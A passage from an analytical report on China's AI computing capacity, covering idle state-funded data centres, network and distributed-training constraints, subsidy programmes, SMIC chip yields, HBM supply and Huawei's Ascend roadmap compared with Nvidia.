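Many developers were after subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans rather than an AI business. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), a summary of MIT Technology Review's investigation, describes such firms and says they knew little about AI. Fang Cunbao, a data-centre executive who has since left the industry, said that early entrants had made money and that those who remained were "chasing policy loopholes".

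Such plans could be very large. In May 2024 Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far north-east, signed a 14-billion-yuan deal for a data centre with a construction company from Hainan, at the opposite end of the country, according to The Star. The sum is about a third of all the state spending on computing centres that Reuters found for 2023 to mid-2025, so much of it may have been private money or may never have been spent. Where such developers did buy good chips, putting idle ones to use is easy, because an owner who wanted a quick profit has little reason to refuse a buyer.

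### Distance

Critics usually complain that western centres are too far from their customers. Beijing wanted signals to take no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but the project manager quoted in Malay Mail said that many remote centres still missed this target. Indirect fibre routes cause part of the delay. Data from Qingyang, in Gansu, travel west to Lanzhou, then south-east to Xi'an, and then towards the coast.

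Long-distance data lines are also a cost. Hanso puts the price of a private line carrying 1 gigabit per second at about 160,000 yuan a month, and says this can make up 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. Cheaper electricity in the west covers the cost of a line only at a large site. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. The Strategist gives electricity prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 in the east, so moving a chip west saves at most about 250 yuan a month. A centre therefore needs at least about 640 chips for the saving to cover one line.

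A single 1-gigabit line can support a lot of AI work on text, though. It could deliver the text used to train LongCat-2.0, about 140 terabytes (35 trillion tokens at roughly 4 bytes each), in 13 days. After that, a single-site training run needs almost no outside traffic. Serving users also needs little. The four-card AMD server described in the first section produces 1,300 tokens, or about 5 kilobytes, per second. Even if prompts and formatting multiplied that by a hundred, one line could serve 240 such servers.

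Distance alone is a weak reason for an AI chip to be idle. The Strategist argues that inference belongs in the east because it needs fast networks. Online games and share trading do need them, but a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, while a signal travels through 2,000 kilometres of fibre and back in about 20 milliseconds. Better routes can remove much of the remaining delay.

### Operators, size and the move to inference

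Some owners don't know how to sell computing power, a problem that a better operator can fix without replacing any chips. A manager at a local data investment company said that Zhongwei's centre still earned its money mainly by renting out racks, according to Hanso. AIwire reported that Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, blamed the industry's troubles largely on "inexperienced players", both companies and local governments.

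Small clusters are a harder problem. Helen Fang of HSBC told The Star that many idle centres were too small for mainstream demand. Wuxi's platform may indicate their size. It has 3,555 petaflops spread over 20 centres, an average of about 555 cards per centre if all the cards are Ascend 910Bs. Repeating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training on that many cards would take about seven and a half years at the efficiency assumed earlier for LongCat-2.0.

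Someone could in principle move the servers from twenty small centres into one building and buy a new network for them. But a city that bought its chips to build up a local industry would have to let another city take them.

Small centres can still run finished models, and this work, called inference, accounts for most of the growth in demand. The boom's original business was renting clusters to firms that wanted to train their own models, but AIwire reports that only about 10% of the firms registered to build large models in 2024 were still active at the end of that year. Renting chips for inference could replace some of the lost business.

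Sources disagree on how far the shift from training to inference has gone. CAICT's April 2026 report says that more than 70% of computing demand still comes from training large models and that inference will eventually account for more than 70%. But a footnote in the same report cites an IDC forecast that inference would make up 72.6% of China's AI computing in 2025. If IDC was right, inference, which can use small centres, is already the larger market.

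### Chips that few customers can use

State-funded centres had informal orders to favour Chinese chips before the formal instruction of 2025, according to The Star. A former manager at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, told the newspaper in 2024 that these chips worked only with certain models. A company that wanted to use a foreign model had to find Nvidia cards elsewhere.

This cause has weakened for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories now publish strong models, and DeepSeek has released Ascend versions of its basic tools. The Shenzhen engineers who adapted V4-Pro nearly tripled their MFU on the Ascend 910C by rewriting software. A few good engineers may therefore help an idle Ascend cluster more than new hardware would.

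Owners of less common chips can get help from fewer people. CAICT says companies may have to rewrite large amounts of code to move a model from one maker's chips to another's. A laboratory will do that work to use 50,000 cards, but is unlikely to do it for 800 cards in a county town.

The number of makes of chip keeps growing. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) reports that nearly every maker of computing hardware showed its own supernode at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Huawei's connects 1,024 Ascend 950s. A centre that buys a supernode gets a block of identical, closely linked chips, which is much better for training than batches of older servers, but it will be hard to connect that block to another maker's.

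### What the government's remedies have achieved

Beijing's largest programme for distributing computing power helped to leave public chips idle. "Eastern Data, Western Computing" began in February 2022 with plans for eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, to process eastern data where land and renewable electricity were cheap. By June 2024 direct investment in the hubs exceeded 43.5 billion yuan. Hanso cites an official who put the total at more than 200 billion yuan, including the further investment this had attracted.

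The programme produced computing capacity in the west, including the Horinger site that Epoch AI studied. But the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association found that only 34 to 41% of racks were in use in three of the ten clusters, and that many western centres mainly stored data. Chinese analysts called this "Eastern Data, Western Storage". According to Hanso, the government's 60% utilisation target also applied to racks, so an owner could meet it with storage servers and leave every accelerator idle.

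In 2025 the state planner began to scrutinise centres planned after 20 March more closely and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. The Strategist adds that cities whose existing data centres run below 50% may not build new large ones. These rules address the right causes, especially small clusters, but they came after the boom and didn't stop building in remote places. Reuters found 12.4 billion yuan of state investment in the first part of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. Hanso describes one project there, a 2.3-billion-yuan centre 50 kilometres from the border with Kazakhstan.

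Local governments use subsidies to attract customers to existing chips. Since 2023 they have issued compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's computing bill. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer western cities, so the vouchers can draw customers to the places that need them least. Hohhot has a yearly AI fund of 128 million yuan, and vouchers are the largest item in it that Lian lists. A voucher can persuade a start-up to try an unfamiliar chip, but it doesn't make a group of 500 cards able to work as a training cluster.

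The electricity subsidy that began in November 2025, which covers up to half the power bill of centres that use Chinese chips, is weaker still. At 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, half the bill for an Ascend is about 225 yuan a month, while an H100 rented for about 9,400 yuan a month even at the depressed prices of early 2025. The Strategist says the subsidy raises utilisation, but a discount of that size would rarely decide which chip a customer rents.

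A more ambitious plan would sell spare computing power through one national network. The industry ministry published it on 30 May 2025 (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*) and is working on it with the three state telecom operators. The plan called for common standards and national, regional and industry platforms by 2026, and for standardised connections between public centres across the country by 2028. A separate ministry campaign, translated in CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, includes reducing overcapacity at individual data centres.

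CAICT says the network should give each block of computing power an identifier, rather like a web address, that records its location, type and size. Gateways at the centres would report how busy the chips are. A customer would state what a job needs, and the scheduling software would find a suitable centre and charge by the card-hour or the finished task. Chen Yili of CAICT told a conference in 2025 that users would not need to worry about which chips ran their jobs.

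Chen's promise is realistic for a customer who buys tokens, because the centre installs the model and the customer sees only the answers, but not for a laboratory that brings its own training program, which will run only on the chips its engineers wrote it for. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, the platform may have to let customers choose their hardware. That would help fill the Nvidia clusters but might do little to fill Huawei's.

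Reported results are modest. Wuxi's platform had sold only about 24 million yuan of computing when CAICT described it. Shenzhen's network has used idle graphics chips, but CAICT's example is rendering images for animation and design companies, which splits into thousands of independent jobs and is unrelated to training models.

Giving stronger operators control of idle chips may help more. China Mobile and China Telecom already have platforms that can manage other owners' idle computing power. In March 2025, Goodrich predicted that the government would take over failing centres and give them to more capable companies, but no public count of transferred chips seems to exist.

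Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* argues for patience. After the dot-com crash, 85 to 95% of new American fibre was unused by some estimates, and companies such as Google and Netflix later used it to grow. But fibre keeps its value for decades, while Liang Wenfeng expected a good Nvidia chip to last five years. Many of the cards that cities bought in 2023 will reach that age before the ministry's network is due to be finished.

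### What has to travel between the chips

All these platforms pool computing power by sending whole jobs to whichever centre has room. Pre-training a large model on scattered chips would mean splitting one job among the centres, which is much harder.

A hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters, all active, in 100 layers, and trains on 4 million tokens per step. The chips represent each token as a list of about 13,000 numbers, which every layer changes. About 3,100 Ascend 910Bs at 30% MFU could do the arithmetic for one step in 16 seconds.

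The chips exchange three things during those 16 seconds. Chips that share a layer have to add up their partial results before the next calculation can start, about twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. Each group of chips also passes the list of numbers for each token to the group with the next layers, which later sends corrections back. At the end of the step, the chips average the corrections for every parameter across all copies of the model.

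Now suppose that half the chips are in another city and that the link between the two carries 100 gigabits per second in each direction. At Hanso's price per gigabit, such a link would cost 16 million yuan a month, as much as renting 1,700 H100s in early 2025, although a bulk buyer would probably pay less. With two bytes per number, the traffic depends on where the engineers cut the model:

| What the two sites share | Data sent each way per step | Time on the link | Share of time spent calculating if nothing overlaps |
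|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 42,000 GB | 55 minutes | 0.5% |
| One copy each, averaged at every step | 400 GB | 32 seconds | 33% |
| The first 50 layers at one site, the rest at the other | 104 GB | 17 seconds, there and back | 49% |
| One copy each, averaged every 100 steps | 4 GB on average | 0.3 seconds on average | 98% |

Engineers can improve on the figures in the last column by having the chips calculate and send data at the same time. Dividing the layers between sites then works fairly well, because the chips can send early parts of the batch while they process later ones. Overlapping barely helps when chips at different sites share a layer, because the traffic takes 55 minutes and the arithmetic only 16 seconds, so those chips have to be in the same building, and preferably in the same supernode. Even there, the Shenzhen team's chips spent about half their running time on communication.

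Averaging the two copies of the model every 100 steps changes the training, because the copies learn from different text and drift apart between exchanges. The result may be worse than a single model that all the chips had updated together. Each site also needs enough chips to hold and train a complete copy, which rules out the small centres.

Larger clusters make the link a bigger obstacle. With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic for one step would take 1.6 seconds, but the same amount of data would still have to cross the link. Mixture-of-experts models add to the problem, because the sites have to average corrections for all the parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the corrections come to 3.2 terabytes and would take more than four minutes to cross the link, even though the model does only a quarter as much arithmetic per token as the invented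 one.

### The 98% claim for a 40-city network

Chinese media have claimed that a national research network has largely overcome these problems. The Future Network Test Facility began operating on 3 December 2025 and connects 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Its pooled computing power is supposed to be 98% as efficient as a single data centre.

The figure is an unverified press claim. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, traces it to news reports, not a technical paper. The article doesn't give the number or make of the chips or list the sites that took part. Introl leaves open whether the claim would hold up in sustained use.

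Liu Yunjie, who directs the project, said that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters typically needs more than 500,000 training steps. He said each step takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. Based on these figures, a full run would take about 93 days with the network and about 208 days without it.

In another test, his team sent 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in just under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. The calculation above used the same speed, and it showed that averaging a 200-billion-parameter model's corrections across the sites at every step would double the length of each step. To lose only 2%, the sites would have to divide the layers and overlap the traffic well, average the copies much less often, or use a faster link than in the telescope test, all of which are possible. The table gives exactly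 98% for a run that averages every 100 steps, but that figure leaves out any loss in the model's quality.

Liu's comparison for the telescope data makes ordinary internet look too slow. He said the transfer would have taken 699 days over ordinary internet, which implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second. A 1-gigabit line of the kind Hanso prices would have taken about a week.

The network's advantage over a bad connection is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with a single building. To judge the 98% figure, an outsider would need to know the model's size, the number of chips at each site, how often the sites exchanged corrections, and how good the finished model was compared with one trained on a single cluster.

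### Mixing makes of chip

Differences between chips cause delays even when the chips are side by side. Suppose half the chips in a cluster are Ascend 910Bs, which peak at 320 trillion FLOP per second, and half are 910Cs, which peak at 800 trillion. If every chip gets the same amount of text, the 910Cs finish early and sit idle, and the cluster delivers only 57% of its combined speed. Engineers can give each 910C two and a half times as much text so that all the chips finish together.

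That works because both chips come from Huawei and run the same software. With chips from two makers, engineers need a second version of every kernel. Each maker also supplies its own programs for sending data between chips, and Nvidia's cannot exchange data directly with Huawei's, so the data may have to pass through the servers' ordinary memory. The two kinds of chip can also round numbers differently, which makes it harder to find which part of the cluster caused a sudden rise in the model's error.

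Cunningham found only limited public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. Some Chinese platforms, such as SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink, can assign separate jobs to different hardware and make it easier to move a model from one maker's chips to another's. CAICT describes shared programming frameworks for several makers' chips as work in progress.

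Reinforcement learning is a better fit for chips of different types in distant centres. A uniform cluster can update the model while other centres, with whatever chips they have, generate the answers it learns from. The cluster has to send those centres a fresh copy of the model from time to time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters at one byte each, sending a copy takes 38 minutes on a 1-gigabit-per-second line and 23 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. The centres send back text, which takes up almost no capacity.

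### What 100,000 idle chips would yield

Nobody has published an inventory of idle public chips, so the percentages below are assumptions. The estimate starts with 100,000 idle accelerators and removes those too old for a large model, then those in clusters of fewer than 1,000, then those of minority brands. Each percentage applies to the chips left after the previous step.

| Step | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
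|---|---|---|---|
| Idle public accelerators | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Recent enough (50%, 70% or 80%) | 50,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
| In clusters of at least 1,000 (20%, 40% or 60%) | 10,000 | 28,000 | 48,000 |
| Of a widely used brand (60%, 75% or 90%) | 6,000 | 21,000 | 43,000 |
| Days to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training if all the chips formed one cluster | 255 | 73 | 35 |

The cluster share matters most and is the least certain. The average centre in Wuxi has fewer than 1,000 chips, but one site like China Mobile's in Harbin, with 18,000, holds as many as about 32 average Wuxi centres. The brand share is also a guess. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon alone shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025 and lists half a dozen smaller makers, but the buyers are unknown.

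The last row assumes that all the remaining chips are Ascend 910Bs with the efficiency Cunningham used for LongCat-2.0 (30% MFU and progress 74% of the time). It also assumes that they are all in one place, which they aren't. If the middle case's 21,000 chips were split into ten clusters of about 2,000, each cluster would take more than two years to pre-train V4-Pro. A laboratory lucky enough to find 5,000 chips together would take ten months. In 90 days, those 5,000 could train a model roughly a quarter the size of V4-Pro, with about 13 billion active parameters, on 35 trillion tokens.

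The ten clusters would be more useful for trial runs. A trial with a tenth of V4-Pro's active parameters and a tenth of its training text would take one cluster about eight days, so a laboratory could test ten ideas at once and keep its own best chips for the final run.

The middle case removes 79,000 chips, of which 49,000 are recent enough but belong to small clusters or minority brands. Many of these could run models for users. V4-Flash takes up 284 GB at one byte per parameter, so it fits in a single server with eight 64-GB cards. Cunningham estimates that about 12,000 newer Ascends running V4-Flash could process 10 trillion tokens a day, the upper end of his range for demand from DeepSeek's paying customers. The 910B has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so if its output is also half, the same work would take about 24,000 of the public chips.

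Moving that work to public centres would free the 12,000 newer chips for DeepSeek to train on. If they are Ascend 950DTs on one network, they could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 79 days, almost as fast as the 21,000 public chips could if someone brought them all together.

The exchange would free only the chips a laboratory now uses to serve customers, and those would help with training only if they are good enough for it and already share a network. The laboratory would also have to entrust its customers' data to dozens of local operators, keep a model running on servers it doesn't control, and write new software for every less common chip brand it accepts. A large cloud company could do this more easily than DeepSeek, because it already runs data centres in many cities and has more inference to move.

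## Judging whether state money can produce more chips

In any one year, the number of chips a buyer can obtain is the smaller of two numbers:

chips obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (number that suppliers can deliver)

The Ascend 950DT, the Huawei chip meant for training, makes a convenient example. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000 and estimates that Huawei can make 320,000 of them in 2026. If Huawei sold them to the highest bidders, Chinese buyers together would get the following:

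| Total budget | Chips it could buy at $20,000 | Chips obtained | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.2 billion | 160,000 | 160,000 | $20,000 |
| $6.4 billion | 320,000 | 320,000 | $20,000 |
| $12.8 billion | 640,000 | 320,000 | $40,000 |
| $25.6 billion | 1,280,000 | 320,000 | $80,000 |

The first doubling of the budget doubles the number of chips. Later doublings raise the price without adding chips, and they change who gets them. A laboratory with $1 billion could buy 50,000 chips at the old price of $20,000, but only 25,000 at $40,000. If Huawei keeps its price down instead, buyers have to queue, as they already do for the 950DT.

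This test covers a single year. Over a longer period, high prices and state investment can pay for new factories if suppliers will sell the machines to equip them, so whether state money helps depends on which step of production limits output.

### From a silicon wafer to a finished Ascend

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on it with light, and other machines etch the pattern, deposit new layers and check for faults. The factory then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. An Ascend 950 uses two computing dies, which a packaging company mounts on a common base with the memory.

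The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML does not ship them to China (Live Trading News, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*), so SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and costs more. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch expects a gap of that size to last until 2030.

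Money has not closed this gap so far. China bought $49.3 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than a third of world sales, according to Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026). It also has a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, but Xataka's *China tiene un plan para conseguir algo insólito* reports that it has not yet made a working chip. The government wants to make chips with the machine in 2028. Many analysts consider 2030 more realistic, and Epoch expects it to take longer.

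Buyers have had more success with the other machines. A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that SMIC had enough lithography machines for 7-nanometre (7 nm) chips, the generation used for Ascends. According to the passage quoted by SemiWiki, SMIC lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, cites the same report as saying that SMIC had since acquired some of them. Chinese toolmakers are also improving, and American Affairs predicts that by 2028 any new Chinese chip factory could get half its tools at home. A shortage of the other half could still stop production, because a factory needs every type of tool.

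SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity will grow from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, can reportedly make 7 nm chips too, but its output would reach only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). Many designers want this capacity, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes it as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them.

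Much of what SMIC makes at 7 nm is unusable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in September 2026 that SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is 26% at 7 nm, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to Live Trading News. Goldman Sachs gives a similar figure of 23% for 2026 and expects it to reach 75% only in 2035, according to World Journal's *中國先進製程自給率 10年料增至66%*.

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch's example is a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, the yield of a larger die would be:

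yield = 0.70^(area in square millimetres ÷ 137)

This gives yields of 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies of the older Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies of the 950. CSIS counted about 80 of the larger dies on a wafer, and about 140 of the smaller ones would fit. One wafer therefore provides enough good dies for about 7 of the 910C or 25 of the 950. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much total computing power.

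McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, takes the 950's lower speed as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. The yield calculation suggests that making the chip smaller was also a sensible response to that difficulty. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, TechInsights judged SMIC's newest process, N+3, unsuitable for AI chips because their dies are so much larger than those in phones. That objection is weaker now that Huawei has made the dies smaller, and Epoch believes that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3.

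Even with a 26% yield, SMIC could make the dies for all of the 950s that Epoch estimates for 2026, about 1.07 million including the slower 950PR. If a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, as Epoch assumes for the 910C, Huawei needs about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. SMIC needs the rest for phone chips and other designers' chips, so China as a whole can be short of wafers even while something else limits production of Huawei's training chips.

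### High-bandwidth memory

They are probably waiting for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to make in quantity. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year shows how little of the memory is both Chinese and fast:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
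|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1,500,000 | |

Measured by peak speed, the total equals about 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing prompts. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products.

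The past figures also overstate Huawei's own capacity. TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei despite the export controls, and these supplied much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. From 2027, Huawei will have to rely mostly on SMIC for dies and on CXMT for HBM.

Epoch has projected how many Ascend accelerators Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It starts with SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT devotes to HBM at the end of each year: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished accelerator. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other designers compete for it, and adds the small output of another Chinese company, XMC. After subtracting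 production losses, it divides the usable memory by the amount each Ascend needs. It repeats the calculation for Nvidia, assuming the company gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028.

Nvidia's lead in total compute is then its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory. The same method works for memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
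|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The HBM shortage eases quickly in this projection, which accounts for all of the improvement in total compute. Huawei falls further behind in compute per gigabyte, which cancels much of the gain. Its output grows from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's grows to almost 100 million. The 200-fold gap in 2026 excludes the stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory, so it isn't a forecast of Huawei's actual output that year. Including them narrows the gap to about 25-fold.

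Nvidia's ninefold lead in compute per gigabyte for 2028 depends on one product that does not exist yet, the Rubin Ultra. Epoch assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports put the figure at about 1,000. If Nvidia built only that version, it could make far fewer chips from the same HBM. Its lead per gigabyte would fall to little more than twofold, and the total gap would shrink to about 25 times. With 192 gigabytes, another reported option, the total gap would be about 130 times. The direction of the forecast is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap it predicts.

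Huawei's total output could stay nearly flat in 2027 unless yields improve or it makes many more chips with slower memory. The 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in the table equal about 350,000 H100e, and Huawei cannot make more once the foreign HBM is gone. If CXMT expands steadily, it will have about three and a half times as many wafers for 2027's chips as for 2026's. That would add roughly 300,000 H100e of 950DTs, almost replacing the lost 910Cs. This fits the warning by Alibaba's Eddie Wu that compute would probably be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

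Packaging is less of an obstacle, because Chinese companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and American controls do not cover many of the bonding machines they need. But a failed package can waste two good dies and all the memory mounted beside them. Huawei also plans to put more silicon into every package, which gives its suppliers more chances to make a mistake.

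### What the state pays for

State money is most useful when it is invested in factories. In 2024 state banks put $47.5 billion into a new chip fund, according to RANE's *China's Chip Advances Increase Beijing's Leverage in Talks With the U.S* (2025). That is about as much as the whole Chinese chip industry invested in 2025. Goldman expects that yearly investment to rise from $45.7 billion to $82.2 billion in 2030, with foundries such as SMIC and memory makers such as CXMT accounting for 80 to 85% of it (El Cronista's *China le disputa a Estados Unidos los semiconductores*).

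Goldman forecasts that the domestic supply of advanced wafers will grow by 46% a year and that the shortfall will narrow from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). World Journal gives the 2035 supply as 410,000 wafers a month. At 46% annual growth, that implies about 9,300 a month in 2025, a fifth of SemiAnalysis' figure of 45,000 for SMIC. The two estimates roughly agree if Goldman counts only the usable share of each wafer, since 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000. In that case, much of the forecast growth comes from higher yields. Money pays for the engineers and test wafers needed to raise yields, but the improvement takes years.

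HBM production should increase sooner. Goldman expects CXMT to meet 40% of Chinese HBM demand by 2028. In an optimistic Epoch scenario for 2030, China's HBM capacity is 18 times its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least four times ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of China's total stock.

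The chip fund cannot simply buy the missing memory, even though it has enough money. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e. This would cost just over $40 billion, which the fund could pay, but Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Buying shares in AI companies does not increase the supply of chips. A state fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, about 2% of the total. At Epoch's price, that would buy roughly 7,500 Ascend 950DTs. But according to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng did not expect to find enough chips that year to spend the whole round on. The stake may have other benefits, such as goodwill with state-owned suppliers, but there is no public evidence that it brought DeepSeek any chips.

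Cheaper electricity has a similarly small effect. The subsidy for centres that use Chinese chips saves up to about 225 yuan a month per Ascend, or about $2,000 over five years, which is a tenth of the price of a 950DT. An operator with a fixed budget could then buy up to a tenth more chips, if Huawei has them to sell.

Public data centres affect supply in two opposite ways. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* describes a rule that requires state-funded centres to use Chinese AI chips and made those less than 30% complete remove foreign components. Chipmakers can therefore count on orders even for products that private customers would not choose, so it is safer for them to invest. In the meantime, however, every 950DT that goes to a public centre is one a laboratory cannot buy, and it may end up in a small cluster that nobody can use for training.

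| State spending | What it can change | Earliest large effect on the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in memory factories | HBM supply | 2027 to 2028 |
| Investment in SMIC and other foundries | Wafer capacity, and yield more slowly | 2027 for capacity, the 2030s for yield |
| Development of EUV machines | Transistor density | 2028 if the government's target holds, probably after 2030 |
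| Shares in AI laboratories | Which laboratory can afford the chips | None |
| Cheaper electricity | Running costs | None |
| Public data centres with Chinese chips | Chipmakers' confidence to invest | Several years |

### The case that the gap will last

McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia by making more chips. He assumes, very generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still shrink relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia would also be making more chips, and faster ones. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total computing power.

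Epoch's later estimate for 2026 is also just under 4%. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2% of American output. The three estimates are not fully independent, because McGuire and Epoch both rely on the companies' published plans and on research by SemiAnalysis.

Forecasters have underestimated China before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and Epoch now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. Goldman has raised its forecast of Chinese chip investment in 2030 by 79% within a year. But much of the 2025 output depended on foreign dies and memory. Chinese plans have also been too optimistic. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* reported in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers wanted to triple the country's output of AI chips in 2026. On Epoch's figures, Huawei has not quite doubled its output.

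Huawei's published plans would not close the gap in speed either:

| Chip | Due | Peak 4-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | SMIC process | Largest linked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2,000 | N+3 | 8,192 chips |
| Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 4,000 | N+3 | 15,488 chips |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 8,000 | probably N+4 | not announced |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 16,000 if the doubling continues | not announced | not announced |

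Nvidia's B300 already reaches 13,500, and Epoch puts the coming Rubin at 35,000. The 970 would be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

The roadmap also requires a lot of silicon. SMIC's N+4 process should fit about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 must come from larger dies or more dies per chip. If the design did not improve, a 970 would use about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950. Huawei would get better chips and make fuller use of its scarce HBM, but each SMIC wafer would yield only about 20% more computing power, so wafers could replace memory as the main limit.

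Huawei's long-term answer is to stack compute dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with small phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia is expected to sell stacked chips in 2028. Large dies are much harder to stack, because one bad die spoils the pair. If only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, both dies in a random pair will work only about 1% of the time.

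### The case for more chips, power and customers

Huawei agrees that its individual chips are weaker and compensates by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system has 384 Ascend 910Cs and almost twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). A customer whose job is too large for one Nvidia rack can do more of it in the Huawei system before data has to cross a slower network.

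Huawei's system uses more electricity than Nvidia's. Live Trading News gives the power draw as 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's. For the same peak speed, Huawei needs about 320 kilowatts more. At 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the higher of the Chinese prices quoted earlier, this adds about 1.2 million yuan ($180,000) a year to running costs, a minor expense for a system that sells for about $8 million. The extra demand would be a serious problem for an American data centre, but China has plenty of power. It added 434 gigawatts of solar and wind capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of all kinds.

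Customers are plentiful too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that his company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. Analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of it to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's software should improve as more laboratories use its chips, because they will find faults in the software and help fix them. Nvidia built its lead in software this way. Better software would let the same number of Ascends do more training.

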